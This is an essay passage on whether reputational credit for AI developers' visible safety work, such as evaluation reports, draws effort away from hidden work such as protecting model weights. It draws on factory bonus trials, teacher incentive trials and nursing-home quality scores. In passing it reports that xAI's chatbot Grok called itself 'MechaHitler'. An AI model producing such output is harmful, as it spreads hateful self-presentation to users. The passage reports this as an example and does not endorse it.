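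In the one-manager example, their formula gives a best reward for reports of 4 − ½(12 − s), where s is the professional credit for each unit of security work. With no such credit, the best reward is −2, as before. If colleagues elsewhere gave security work its full value of 12, the best reward would be 4, and outsiders could safely give reports the credit they deserve. Security engineers move between companies and talk to one another, so some of them may build a reputation on work that the public never sees. That reputation would help the company's hidden work only if the company let them do that work.

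### When credit for reports would reduce security work

Credit for reports reduces hidden work only if reports and hidden work compete for something scarce, and how much they compete probably depends on the tasks. Publishable evaluations and long-term alignment research are likely to be close substitutes because they need similar researchers and the same chips. Evaluations and security need people with different skills, and security needs few chips, so they compete mainly for senior managers' attention and for the patience of colleagues whom both slow down.

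Outsiders must also be unable to tell from the visible work how much hidden work a company does. They often treat a good evaluation report as a sign that the company is careful in general. This makes the problem worse, because the company then gets credit for care that outsiders haven't observed, whether or not it guards its weights. To reward security, outsiders would have to learn something about the security effort itself, for instance by seeing an evaluation that could only have been run on a well-isolated computer system.

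A small, well-informed audience could make up for a large, poorly informed one. In another extension of Mani and Mukand's model, two groups of voters each observe only the good they care about, and the government can favour the minority's good if the minority sees it clearly enough. Similarly, a few large customers who inspect a developer's security before signing a contract could outweigh a much larger public that reads only the headlines.

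The condition that hidden work doesn't pay for itself is the most likely to fail. Good security also protects trade secrets. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) point out in *Safeguarding the safeguards* that alignment work makes AI systems more useful as well as less dangerous, because a model that does what its developer intends is a better product. They advise governments and foundations to fund the alignment work that reduces risk most relative to how useful it makes AI systems, since companies already have strong reasons to make their systems useful.

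Commercial value doesn't necessarily remove the tilt toward reports, though. In the example with γ = 0.5, suppose that each unit of security work saves the company 3 by protecting its secrets. Without any credit for reports, the company would do 8 units of reports and 14 of security. With a reward of 6 for reports, it would do 16 units of reports and 10 of security. That is more security than the company did when security had no commercial value, but the reward still reduces it by the same 4 units.

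If the company needed a definite level of security and would lose a great deal without it, it would instead protect that level and take the time from other work. But a company that has to cut some controls will presumably keep those that protect its own secrets and drop those that mainly protect other people. Similarly, alignment work that improves today's product seems fairly safe from cuts, more so than research on failures that no customer has encountered yet.

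### Four predictions

If reputation is drawing safety effort toward visible work, hidden work should lag when visible work starts to earn more credit, as it might if large customers asked for system cards or newspapers compared them. Hidden work would shrink if the two kinds of work were strong substitutes, and otherwise it would grow more slowly than visible work. The prediction would fail if credit for reports rose sharply and people with access to a company then found that its hidden work had grown as fast as its visible work.

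Developers should also do much more hidden work once a failure draws attention to it. A publicised break-in or theft makes outsiders ask about security and learn how to judge it, at least for a while. In the table above, moving from poor to full visibility raises security from 8 units to 12.7, while reports fall from 17 to 12.7. Visible work should therefore fall somewhat after such a failure, and some of the gain in security should fade as people stop asking.

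When an outside rater starts scoring an item that companies had left hidden, that item should improve faster than similar items that remain unscored. The comparison with unscored items is needed because companies may be getting better at everything. Researchers would also need to check the work as well as the paperwork, since a company can raise its score by describing controls it already had. And a rater may choose an item because companies have begun to publish more about it, which would make scoring appear to have a larger effect than it does.

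Finally, the tilt should be weaker where staff care about the hidden task, though this depends on how they care. If engineers just enjoy security work, they will do more of it at every level of reward, but credit for reports may reduce it by as much as before. If neglecting security bothers them more the further it slips, they will resist the shift. Suppose, in the original example, that each further unit of neglect adds twice as much to the discomfort as before. Then a reward of 6 for reports cuts security from 10 units to about 8.3, rather than to 6. At a company, managers make many of these decisions, so staff would need enough influence to refuse a transfer or to make their departure damaging. The finding in *Part II* that professionalisation gives an agency a sense of mission may be relevant here, because professional standards are one way people come to care about work that outsiders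 don't see.

### What else could explain neglected hidden work

A company could appear to neglect hidden work for reasons unrelated to reputation, and these explanations lead to different predictions. The company may be racing its competitors and saving money wherever it can. Its managers may not know how serious a risk is. It may be doing the work well and have good reason to keep quiet about it. Or the work may be so difficult that much effort has produced little.

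| Main cause | When credit for reports rises | After a failure | When a rater starts scoring a hidden item | Where staff care about hidden work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Hidden work lags | It jumps if the public hears of the failure | That item improves faster than unscored ones | It lags less |
| Racing and cost | No direct effect | It rises if the failure was expensive, even if nobody outside knows | Little change, unless the fix is cheap | Little change while money and time are short |
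| Ignorance of the risk | No direct effect | It rises once managers understand what happened, even in private | Improvement only if the score teaches managers something | More hidden work, because staff warn managers |
| Legitimate secrecy | No effect on the work | More disclosure, but similar work | More disclosure where it is safe | No clear effect on what outsiders see |
| Technical difficulty | No direct effect | More spending, with slow results | Slow improvement despite real effort | More effort, with slow results |

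A lag in hidden work is weak evidence on its own, because racing to release products could also cause it. When AI attracts more attention, companies probably get more credit for safety and face more pressure to release products at the same time. A company that gained a lot of credit for its reports while under little competitive pressure would help separate the two explanations.

A jump after a public failure is also ambiguous, because managers learn about the risk in the same week as the public. Failures a company discovers privately would be more informative. If managers were merely ignorant of the risk, they should respond to a serious private failure much as they would to a public one. If they respond strongly only when the news gets out, reputation is the more likely reason. Outsiders rarely hear about private failures, so this evidence would have to come from inspectors, courts or former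 employees.

Secrecy and technical difficulty are easier to test for anyone with inside access to the company. If secrecy is the explanation, an inspector should find plenty of good security that the company hadn't described. If technical difficulty is the explanation, the inspector should find large budgets and capable people who have made little progress. A few weaknesses wouldn't rule out either explanation, because a skilled attacker can usually find something wrong with a well-run system.

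More than one explanation may be true, and racing in particular could strengthen the effect of reputation. When a company is in a hurry, its best engineers and managers have less spare time, so evaluation reports and security compete more directly for their time.

### Legible and illegible safety problems

In 2025 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, made an argument that resembles the multitask claim. He divides safety problems into legible ones, which company leaders and policymakers can understand, and illegible ones, which are obscure or fall into a common blind spot. He argues that leaders are unlikely to release an AI system while a legible problem looks unsolved, but may well release it while illegible problems remain.

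Wei Dai argues that solving legible problems can therefore do harm. Suppose that a legible problem would take two years to solve and an illegible one five, and that leaders will release a powerful system as soon as the legible one appears to be solved. They release it with three years of work on the illegible problem still to do. If extra researchers solve the legible problem in one year, four years of work remain. He concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value for preventing catastrophe, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

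This argument is about when companies release AI systems, whereas the multitask claim is about how they divide their effort. The argument about release would hold even if legible and illegible problems had separate staff and budgets, and even if no company cared about its reputation. Legible problems also differ from visible work. Theft of model weights is a highly legible problem because anyone can understand theft, but the work of preventing it is mostly hidden. A developer could correct a tilt toward visible work by hiring more security engineers and still release a model too early because its leaders had overlooked a problem.

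Guest and colleagues described a similar danger two years earlier. A company bears only part of the harm its system might do, so some alignment work could make the system safe enough for the company to want to release it but not safe enough for everyone else. They also warn that alignment work can create a false sense of security. They are more hopeful than Wei Dai, however, because they think measures such as outside audits and licensing could reduce these dangers enough to make support for alignment work very beneficial overall.

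The main objection to Wei Dai's argument is that leaders may not wait for legible problems to be solved before releasing AI systems. One critic noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders release systems regardless, solving a legible problem is useful and doesn't make the release happen sooner. The argument's strength therefore depends on how often an unsolved problem delays a release, which could vary by company and by problem.

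Another critic was suspicious of any argument that a plain improvement is bad because people will respond to it badly. The usual answer is that the improvement is still good, and that one should work on the bad response instead. Wei Dai replied that people who build more capable AI could defend themselves the same way, since much of the harm from their work also depends on what others do with it. The critic agreed that work on legible problems can be harmful, but he thought this was because the methods people use on them often make the illegible problems worse. His main example was training models on human ratings of their answers.

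Wei Dai also considers a reply that he attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, which is that researchers may have to solve a legible problem, such as aligning today's models, before they can learn how to solve a less legible one, such as aligning much more capable models. Wei Dai questions whether solving the second problem depends on solving the first, and asks whether some even less legible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on.

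## Experiments on rewarding one task out of two

In the model, a reward for visible work reduces hidden work only if the two compete for the agent's effort. Researchers can test whether rewards have this effect on real people by randomly choosing who gets a reward for one task and measuring work on both tasks. The hard part is measuring the unrewarded task without the workers' knowledge, because people who know someone is checking their work may take care over it even without a reward.

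### A quantity bonus in five Chinese factories

Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) used secret inspectors to get round this difficulty in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*. Between 2009 and 2012 they ran nine sessions in five factories in Fujian, China. The 126 workers did simple jobs such as packing wall clocks, wedging parts into clock mechanisms and plugging circuits into alarms. Managers recorded how many units each worker produced, but they inspected at most 5% of the goods and didn't note who had made a faulty one, so workers risked little by being careless.

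The inspectors checked every unit, in a separate room or while the workers were off duty, and recorded each worker's mistakes. This gave Hong and colleagues 2,272 hourly observations of both quantity and quality.

A session usually lasted three days. Nothing changed on the first day. On the second, a random half of the workers got a letter offering a bonus for that day's output, and the rest got one that only thanked them for their hard work. The two groups swapped on the third day. In one session, workers who had been wedging about 600 clock parts an hour could earn an extra 0.2 yuan for every part above 700. The bonus was worth about 40% of base salary. Nobody told the workers that they were in an experiment.

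With the bonus, workers produced 16.2% more per hour than with the thank-you letter, and their defect rate was 72.4% higher. The defect rate is the number of mistakes a worker made in an hour divided by the number they could have made. Both changes are in the direction the model predicts for tasks that are substitutes.

The 72.4% figure is easy to misread, though. Defects were rare on all three days. The average defect rate was 1.2% with the thank-you letter and 1.6% with the bonus, a rise of about a third that narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 5% level. The 72.4% comes from a regression that follows each worker over time and uses the logarithm of the defect rate. About a quarter of the hours had no defects, and zero has no logarithm, so Hong and colleagues added one ten-millionth to every rate. On that scale, going from no defects to a defect rate of 1% is an enormous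 change. If only six hours in every hundred changed in this way, that would account for nearly all of the 72.4%. Hong and colleagues report that their results hold if they add a different amount or use the plain defect rate. So quality probably did fall, but it is safer to say that defects rose by about a third.

Output still rose after subtracting the defects, so the bonus may have been worth paying. Hong and colleagues didn't calculate whether it was. That would depend on the cost of a faulty alarm.

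The thank-you letter itself raised output by 9.4% over the first day, with no significant change in defects in the regression. The simple average defect rate rose from 0.9% to 1.2%, but that comparison is distorted because the first day was longer in some sessions than in others. It seems that workers could speed up somewhat without making more mistakes, and that the bonus led them to go faster still at the expense of quality. Hong and colleagues suggest that the letter worked because it made workers feel that managers were paying attention to them.

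### Why the workers' earlier pay mattered

Three of the factories paid a flat hourly wage and two paid mainly by the piece. The bonus came on top of this pay, and workers in the two groups responded to it very differently.

| | Hourly pay (64 workers) | Piece rates (62 workers) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in output, bonus compared with letter | +29.0% | +3.7% |
| Change in defect rate, from the regression | +97.0% | No statistically significant change |
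| Average defect rate with the letter | 2.367% | 0.123% |
| Average defect rate with the bonus | 3.161% | 0.125% |
| Share of hours in which workers with the bonus reached its target | 87% | 31% |

Hong and colleagues think piece-rate workers were already working close to their limit because they had always earned more by producing more. Hourly workers had plenty of room to speed up.

The engineer's cost in the worked example can't produce this difference. Her marginal cost rises in a straight line, so if γ is 0.5, raising her reward from 6 to 12 would cut security by another 4 units, just as the first 6 did. Earlier pay matters only if marginal cost rises at an increasing rate. Hong and colleagues assume this, along with some further conditions on the costs, and prove that the same bonus then raises output less, and lowers quality less, for a worker who already has a higher piece rate.

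If AI developers respond in the same way, a company that already gets a lot of credit for its evaluation reports would shift little effort to them in response to slightly more credit. Researchers who studied that increase might find no effect, even if earlier credit had led the company to move many engineers to work on the reports.

Comparing piece-rate with hourly workers gives weaker evidence than comparing the bonus with the letter, because Hong and colleagues randomised the bonus but not whether workers were already paid by the piece or by the hour. All the piece-rate workers either wedged clock parts or twisted metal thread, while the hourly workers mostly packed and finished products. Clock parts may be harder to get wrong. Hong and colleagues reply that each factory chose its pay system to suit its main products, whereas the experiment used minor jobs that needed little training, and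 that managers saw no fundamental difference between the two groups of workers.

The result for piece-rate workers also offers limited reassurance about quality. The regression estimates that their defects rose by about 49%, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. And since these workers barely increased their output, the trial could hardly show whether they would have sacrificed quality to produce more.

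Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) published the final version under the same title in the *International Economic Review*. Its abstract describes the same pattern, with a trade-off that is statistically significant only for workers on flat pay, but gives no percentages, so the figures here come from the 2015 draft. An earlier draft by Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2013) reports that output rose 25.6% and defects rose 61.3% under the bonus, relative to the first day instead of the day of the thank-you letter.

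### Two trials with teachers

Critics of test-based pay feared that teachers would neglect work that wasn't rewarded. Two large trials have checked for this by giving pupils tests that didn't affect the teachers' rewards.

Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), in *Teacher Incentives*, studied 100 primary schools in western Kenya. In 1998 and 1999 a Dutch charity offered prizes to teachers in 50 of them, chosen at random, if their pupils did well on the district's exams. The prizes ranged from bed linen to a suit and were worth between 21% and 43% of a month's salary. The charity awarded them by school, so every upper-grade teacher in a winning school received one. To stop teachers from keeping weak pupils away, it gave a very low mark to any pupil who missed an exam.

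In the second year, the schools with prizes scored 0.22 standard deviations higher than the others on the formula that determined the winners. A gain of 0.1 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle of the class to just above 54% of it. About two-thirds of the gain came from persuading more enrolled pupils to sit the exams. The rest came from better marks, partly because pupils learned to handle multiple-choice questions.

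The charity also gave pupils a free exam with no link to the prizes. In the second year, when most of its questions required pupils to write in an answer, the schools with prizes scored almost the same as the others. Teachers at the schools with prizes held more exam-preparation sessions than teachers at the other schools, but they were absent just as often, about a fifth of the time, and set no more homework.

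Glewwe and colleagues measured learning beyond the rewarded exams and found no clear gain or loss. Their estimates are fairly imprecise and don't rule out a loss of a tenth of a standard deviation. The result looks more like the distortion Baker described than like displacement. Teachers put extra effort into getting pupils to sit the exams and practising exam technique. Some of that effort taught the pupils little, but teachers don't seem to have taken it from the rest of their teaching.

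Teachers' own accounts made the prizes look more effective. Three-quarters of those interviewed said the prizes had led them to set more homework, but pupils' reports showed no difference in homework between the two groups of schools. The teachers may have said what they thought the interviewers wanted to hear.

The Indian trial had a better result. Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, studied 300 government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh. In 100 of them, each teacher could earn a bonus based on their own pupils' improvement in maths and language. In another 100, the bonus depended on the whole school's improvement, and the remaining 100 had no bonus. The average bonus was only about 3% of a year's salary. After two years, pupils in the schools with bonuses scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in maths and 0.17 higher in language than pupils in the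 schools without them.

The pupils also did significantly better in science and social studies, for which teachers earned no bonus. Muralidharan and Sundararaman found gains on questions that tested understanding as well as on mechanical ones, so the pupils had probably learned more than exam technique. But Glewwe and colleagues point out that some questions in unfamiliar formats and unrewarded subjects were multiple choice, so exam practice could have raised those scores too.

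Muralidharan and Sundararaman had reasons to expect little displacement. In an earlier survey of Indian primary schools, a quarter of teachers were absent on any given day and fewer than half were teaching, so there was little unrewarded effort to displace. Because Indian schools are organised around exams, preparing pupils for a test may not differ much from teaching them well. One teacher also usually taught a class every subject, and a child who reads better will presumably do better in science.

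The Indian result would therefore be a poor guide to an AI company where the same few people write the reports and already do a lot of hidden work.

Both trials measured unrewarded learning mainly by giving pupils more exams. Extra exams are a sensible way to detect narrow coaching, but critics of test-based pay also worried about curiosity and creative thinking, which are hard to test. A teacher could have neglected these while pupils' marks rose in every subject.

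Muralidharan and Sundararaman cite trials in New York and Tennessee in which performance pay didn't improve pupils' learning. If the pay didn't change what teachers did, these trials can't show whether a reward that did would draw effort away from other work.

### Does it matter whether anyone can see the unrewarded task?

Hong and colleagues think that earlier experiments rarely found a trade-off because the employer could usually see the unrewarded work. They cite a 2012 study by Hossain and List in one of the same Chinese factories. Workers there also earned a bonus for quantity, but managers could observe quality, and Hossain and List found no evidence that it fell.

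Chetty, Saez and Sándor paid referees at the *Journal of Public Economics* to send in their reports before a deadline. Referees write for both the editor, who knows who they are, and the submitted paper's authors, who don't, so the trial allows a comparison of the two kinds of work within the same group of people. According to Hong and colleagues, the payment made referees significantly faster and didn't affect the quality of their recommendations to the editor, but the anonymous reports to the authors became slightly shorter. This fits the explanation, since referees cut back only where their reputation wasn't at risk. The evidence is modest, though, because the effect was small and a shorter report may be just as useful.

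In the Chinese trial, piece-rate workers knew that managers couldn't trace their mistakes, but defects didn't clearly increase. So hiding the unrewarded task may not be enough to produce a trade-off. The reward also has to be strong enough to change how people work.

In *Carrots That Look Like Sticks* (2012), Al-Ubaydli and colleagues even found that workers on piece rates produced better work than workers on a flat wage. As the title suggests, workers may take the piece rate as a sign that their work will be checked, since an employer who pays by the piece has a strong reason to check quality. Their effort would then depend on what they believe the employer can see, which may be more than the employer does see.

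Gratitude could have a similar effect. Hong and colleagues describe an experiment by Hossain and Li in which a generous piece rate led people to improve the quality of their work, even though their income didn't depend on quality. Hong and colleagues caution that some of these experiments used temporary workers, who may not behave like regular staff.

Observability probably matters, but the evidence comes mostly from comparing different trials. Hong and colleagues didn't randomise who could see the quality of the work, and their trial differed from Hossain and List's in the job as well as in what managers could observe. A better test would offer every worker in a factory the same bonus and tell a random half that managers would trace faulty units back to them.

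Such a test would still not show why being seen makes a difference. A manager who knows who made the faulty clocks can give that worker worse jobs or let them go, even if the contract doesn't mention quality. In the model, the reward for the second task is then above zero. Some employers make the penalty explicit. Hong and colleagues mention a company, studied by the economist Edward Lazear, whose workers earned a piece rate for fitting car windscreens but had to refit any faulty ones at their own cost.

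If observation works mainly through such consequences, letting outsiders see an AI company's security work would protect that work only if they were likely to act on what they saw. A customer who reads an unfavorable security assessment and renews the contract anyway gives the company little reason to improve.

### From workers to companies

These experiments reward individuals, and the Chinese workers had the bonus for just one working day. A reputational reward goes to an organisation and builds up over years. These differences could make displacement weaker or stronger.

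A worker who packs clocks faster can't hire someone to help keep up the quality, but a company can. Rewarding one task should therefore displace less work on the other in a company than for an individual worker, unless the tasks compete for something the company can't easily buy.

On the other hand, a company has much longer to learn what earns credit. In Kenya, the gain on the formula used to award prizes grew from 0.13 standard deviations in the first year to 0.22 in the second, apparently because teachers had learned how to win. A company can also change whom it hires and promotes, and a three-day trial would miss both effects.

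The Chinese workers also knew exactly what each extra unit would earn, and that the offer would end that evening. An AI developer has to guess how outsiders will interpret a report, and expects to deal with many of the same customers and regulators for years. If those outsiders discover that the developer neglected security, it could lose far more than it gained from the report. That risk should discourage neglect, but only to the extent that the developer expects them to find out.

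The biggest difference from AI companies may be how easily flaws can be detected. An inspector can spot a badly packed clock the same day, and Hong and colleagues could count the defects because they had every unit inspected. A gap in weight security may do no visible damage for years, and no researcher can secretly inspect a random half of AI companies. Evidence about organisations has to come from less controlled sources, such as industries in which outsiders began to publish scores for only some parts of the work.

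## Published quality scores: the nursing-home studies

In April 2002 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that pays for much of the country's nursing-home care, began publishing scores for some aspects of that care but not others. Homes were not paid for good scores, but they could hope to attract more patients with them. Of the closely studied cases, this is probably the most like that of an AI developer that earns a reputation from the visible part of its safety work. Like AI developers, nursing homes are organisations with years to learn what earns credit, and their customers often can't judge the work even after paying for it.

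Konetzka (2012) lists ten scores, six for long-term residents and four for post-acute patients, who come for a short stay after leaving hospital. One of the ten scores was the percentage of residents who needed help with daily activities.

Most of a home's other work had no score, but some information about it was public. State inspectors visited about once a year, checked roughly 190 aspects of the home, and issued a citation for each one that fell below the minimum standard. Families could look up the citations but had trouble using them to compare homes, so in practice unscored care was hidden from them.

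### Lu's evidence that unscored care got worse

In *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, Lu (2012) found that after the scores came out, homes improved on the scored aspects of care and got worse on the unscored ones. She found no evidence that homes had cut the inputs to good care, as they probably would have if they were simply saving money. Homes seem instead to have used much the same resources differently, although Lu inferred this from the results and didn't observe how nurses spent their time.

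A companion paper by Lu, in *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, explains how one can separate the effect of the scores from everything else that was happening in 2002. CMS began with six states (Colorado, Florida, Maryland, Ohio, Rhode Island and Washington) and extended the scores to the whole country in November. Inspectors happened to visit some homes before April and others after it. For 5,434 homes inspected between January and September, she calculated

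effect = (change after April in the six states) − (change after April in the other states)

Anything that changed care by the same amount everywhere cancels out. The remaining difference is the effect of the scores, provided that the two groups of states would otherwise have changed in the same way. Citations had followed parallel trends in the two groups before April, which supports that assumption.

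The percentage of residents with bladder and bowel problems fell by about one percentage point, or 22% of its average level. The percentage who were bedridden also fell, but three other scored measures barely changed. Lu points out that some scores are very hard to improve, because a resident who can no longer move will need help however good the nursing is.

Meanwhile, citations rose by 1.2 per inspection. For comparison, Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2025), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, count an average of 5.4 per inspection between 2013 and 2019. Part of the 1.2 reflects a fall in citations elsewhere, which the estimate assumes would also have happened in the six states. With only six states, stricter inspections in one or two of them that spring could also explain part of the result.

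The extra citations were mainly for residents' quality of life and for administration. Citations for unscored nursing care hardly changed. Lu suggests that some unscored nursing benefits from the same work as scored nursing (a complement, in Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms), while some competes with it for nurses' time (a substitute), so the two effects may cancel out.

Nonprofit homes had fewer citations to begin with, but the scores shifted their care about as much as they shifted care at for-profit homes. The model predicts the same pattern for engineers who simply enjoy security work. Nonprofits that relied more on donations did worse on unscored care, possibly because donors didn't know about it either.

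Lu doesn't conclude that care got worse overall. If CMS had scored the aspects that matter most to residents' health, moving effort toward them could have been a good use of limited staff.

### Evidence from short-stay patients

In 2009 Werner, Konetzka and Kruse studied how published quality scores affected unscored aspects of post-acute care in 13,683 nursing homes. Unscored care improved most in homes that had high scores or improved a lot on scored care. In low-scoring homes, it stayed the same or got worse.

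Werner, Konetzka and Kruse found that the homes that improved most on scored care also improved most on unscored care. If the scores had only shifted effort from unscored to scored care, one would expect those homes to have lost most on unscored care. But this comparison is weaker evidence about cause than Lu's, because nobody chose at random which homes would improve. A home that hires a good director of nursing may get better at everything, and this could hide a modest shift of effort toward the scored tasks.

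The results for low-scoring homes are harder to dismiss. A well-run home may be able to respond to scores by doing more work in total, while a home that is short of nurses has to take the time from unscored work. If so, the same scores could displace little work in one organisation and a lot in another.

A later study, *Impact of Public Reporting on Quality of Postacute Care* (Werner, Konetzka and colleagues, 2009), had a better comparison group. CMS didn't publish these scores for homes with too few patients, so the study used those small homes to estimate what would have happened without publication. In data from 1999 to 2005, two of the three scored measures improved. The study also tracked a broader, unscored measure, which was how often patients went back to hospital within 30 days for a reason that better care might have prevented. This did not significantly improve, and in some cases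 it got worse.

### Why the studies disagree

Lu found the losses mainly in quality of life and administration, whereas the Werner studies measured patients' health. If a home relieved its patients' pain but neglected their social life, the Werner studies would find an improvement and Lu a decline. Their measures are most similar for unscored nursing care, where Lu found little change on average.

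The studies also covered different patients. Inspectors look at the whole home, including residents who have lived there for years and are unlikely to move out over a bad score. Konetzka reports that the scores had no discernible effect on where long-stay residents went. Among short-stay (post-acute) patients, homes that scored well on pain control gained a little market share. Homes therefore had somewhat more reason to use the scores to compete for short-stay patients than for long-stay residents.

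Lu's companion paper covers the first few months after April 2002, when a home mostly had to work with the nurses it already employed. Over several years, a home can hire and train people, so scored work should take less staff time away from unscored work. Lu may have measured a real shift that later shrank.

Researchers also disagree about how much the scores affected demand for a home. Lu found that demand became sensitive to them, but Konetzka describes the effect on market share as small and the improvements in quality as small and inconsistent. Managers may have cared about the scores even if patients didn't. *Health Care Providers and the Public Reporting of Nursing Home Quality* describes a 2004 survey in which 80% of administrators had looked at their first report card, although what they did next depended on whether they thought the scores were valid.

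The reward seems to have grown after 2008, when CMS began giving homes an overall rating of one to five stars. *Written Testimony of Susan Feng Lu* (2023), given to a US Senate committee, cites research showing that one-star homes lost market share and five-star homes gained it. Another study found that homes in competitive markets improved their quality.

Publishing scores doesn't always change how hospitals behave. *Hospital quality reporting and improvement in quality of care* cites a randomised trial in which publication did not significantly improve care for patients with heart attacks or heart failure. Like the teacher trials in New York and Tennessee, this trial can't show what work a stronger reward would displace, because the scores barely affected the work they measured.

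### A distorted score can still be informative

CMS relies heavily on inspections for its star ratings. The inspections are supposed to be unannounced, but newspapers have reported that homes often know when one is coming. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (Chen and Dillender, 2025) used daily records from more than 15,000 homes to see what happens when inspectors arrive.

At the peak of the response to an inspection, nurses worked 8% more hours than usual and nursing assistants 3.4% more. Homes admitted 9% fewer new patients, and temporary discharges rose 4.3%, mostly because homes sent patients to hospital and took them back later. This left more staff for each remaining patient. The day after the inspection ended, staffing fell to slightly below its usual level and admissions returned to normal. Vaccination rates also rose, then fell back over about two weeks as new patients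 replaced those the home had vaccinated.

An inspection rating therefore probably makes a home look better than it usually is. But Chen and Dillender found that the ratings still help predict which homes are better. They couldn't simply compare death rates, because sicker patients may choose different homes. They relied instead on patients' tendency to choose a nearby home. Two similar patients in the same county may go to differently rated homes just because of where they live.

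One study of 5.6 million nursing-home stays estimated that going to a home rated above its state's median reduced a patient's chance of dying within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, about 5% of the average risk. The ratings explained only about a tenth of the variation in how homes affected their patients' survival, so they are useful to a family choosing a home but leave a lot out.

A rating can be inflated and still be useful. Suppose three homes normally deserve 60, 70 and 80 points, and extra staff during an inspection add 12, 8 and 4 points. The inspectors then give them 72, 78 and 84, so a family can still pick the best home. But if the minimum standard is 75, the middle home passes even though it normally falls short. If extra staff could add 25 points to the worst home's score, it would rank first.

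The actual responses partly resemble this example. Chen and Dillender found that homes with poor previous ratings added more staff during inspections than better-rated homes did, which should make homes look more alike. The ratings also predicted survival better among homes that changed their staffing less. So whether a score remains informative depends on how much each organisation can inflate it, and on whether the worst ones can inflate it most.

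*Association of Online Consumer Reviews of Skilled Nursing Facilities With Patient Rehospitalization* reports that earlier evaluations found almost no relationship between the public ratings and whether patients went back to hospital. Those evaluations used a different outcome from Chen and Dillender, and a good home may send a patient to hospital because its nurses noticed a problem.

A score can be informative and still draw effort away from unscored work. If every home neglected residents' social life by the same amount to improve its scores, the scores could still identify the best homes, because a ranking only compares homes with each other. Similarly, evidence that AI developers with better evaluation reports also have better security would not show whether credit for the reports had reduced security at all of them.

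Some evidence suggests that inspections don't draw much effort away from other care. Chen and Dillender found that homes often improved on a particular failing after inspectors cited them for it, though not where the standard was vague and the fines were low. They found little sign that the citations made other aspects of care better or worse.

Gandhi and colleagues found that nursing homes reduced their effort after an inspection and increased it again as the next one approached. Patients were more likely to die when effort was low. In their simulations, unpredictable inspections would save about 12% more lives than the current inspections do, but regulators would have 2.6% less information about the homes in an average week.

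### Moving effort and misreporting

According to Lu, nursing homes moved effort toward the care that was scored, and that care really improved. A home can also raise its score by reporting better care than it gives.

Ody-Brasier and Sharkey (2019), in *Under pressure*, studied what happened when CMS raised the number of nursing hours that homes needed for a given star rating. Homes at risk of losing a star reported more staff. More nurses should have meant fewer bedsores, but bedsores didn't decline. The homes might have hired too few people to make a difference or used them badly, but further analysis gave little support to either explanation. The researchers consider false reporting a strong possibility, though they couldn't prove it.

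The extra staff during inspections are probably real. Chen and Dillender point out that homes submit their payroll data only after the end of the quarter, so inflated figures wouldn't influence an inspector during the visit. An inspector can also see who is at work.

A home may also be able to change which patients count. Its scores included post-acute patients only if they stayed for a minimum time. *Shipping out instead of shaping up* (2013) investigates whether homes avoided counting some patients by sending them back to hospital before then. If they did, scored care could appear to improve while rehospitalisation got worse, the combination that Werner and colleagues found in some cases. For the 2002 scores, Lu found no significant change in how healthy homes' residents were, which suggests that homes weren't choosing easier residents on a large scale.

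| How the home raises its score | What happens to scored care? | What happens to unscored care? | How could researchers detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does more work | It improves | It stays the same or improves | Check both kinds of care |
| It moves effort | It improves | It gets worse | Check unscored care independently |
| It reports falsely | Nothing | Nothing, unless the paperwork takes up nurses' time | Compare reports with payrolls or patients' health |
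| It chooses its patients | Nothing | Nothing, though some patients may suffer | Check whom it admits and sends away |

Homes supply the patient assessments behind many of the scores, so some of the improvements Lu found may be exaggerated. The losses are harder to explain as misreporting, because she took them from inspectors' citations, and overstating residents' health doesn't in itself cause inspectors to find more faults in a home's administration.

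The difference also affects what an audit of the scores can detect. Auditors can make reported nursing hours more accurate by catching homes that invent them. But confirming that scored care has improved doesn't show whether nurses took the time from something else. Similarly, checking that an AI company ran every test whose results it published would expose invented results but not a neglected security team.

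### When companies choose what to publish

CMS chose what to score and reported every home's scores in the same format. A home that did badly on a published score had to improve the care, distort the score or accept the result. Some outside raters also score AI developers, but developers choose much of what they publish, so one that does badly on a test can easily publish results from a different test instead.

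Letting a company choose its own test may reduce displacement, because the company doesn't have to move engineers to look good. But it also makes the results less useful for comparing companies. In the three-home example, the ranking survived because inspectors judged all the homes against the same standard. If each home had chosen its own standard, all three might have reported 90.

When publishing is voluntary, organisations that publish may already differ from those that don't. *Public Reporting of Quality and Clinical Outcomes* compares stroke care in US hospitals that did and didn't take part in public reporting. Patients received all the recommended care 95.2% of the time in participating hospitals and 92.3% in the others, and a difference remained after adjusting for patient and hospital characteristics. Reporting may have improved care, or better hospitals may have been more willing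 to report. Similarly, a developer that publishes a lot about its safety work may be more careful than its competitors for reasons other than publishing.

The staffing problem applies only partly to AI developers. In a nursing home, the same nurses often do both scored and unscored work, and the home may be unable to afford more of them, whereas a large AI company can usually hire. A home that is short of nurses may be more like a developer hurrying to release a model.

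Nonprofit status didn't protect unscored care from the shift toward scored care, so a developer's public-spirited mission may not protect its hidden safety work either. But the nonprofit homes did have fewer citations, and a developer with a sincere mission could still do more hidden safety work overall.

Finally, a provider can gain a better reputation without better information about its quality. In her testimony, Lu described research which found that, in many markets, ratings on Yelp, a website where customers review businesses, influenced demand for nursing homes more than the government's ratings did. Homes with better Yelp ratings earned more, but there was little evidence that the ratings led them to improve care. People choosing an AI company may also rely on a general impression of it, even if somebody publishes a careful score of its safety work.

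## Responsibility ratings, executive bonuses and accident records in other industries

US nursing homes competed on scores that a government agency had chosen. Private raters also score large companies on how they treat workers, customers and the environment, which investors call environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. *Executive Compensation with Environmental and Social Performance* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2025) reports that three-quarters of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, now tie part of their executives' pay to ESG measures. These bonuses give executives a personal stake in how responsible their company looks.

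### When the manager knows how the score will err

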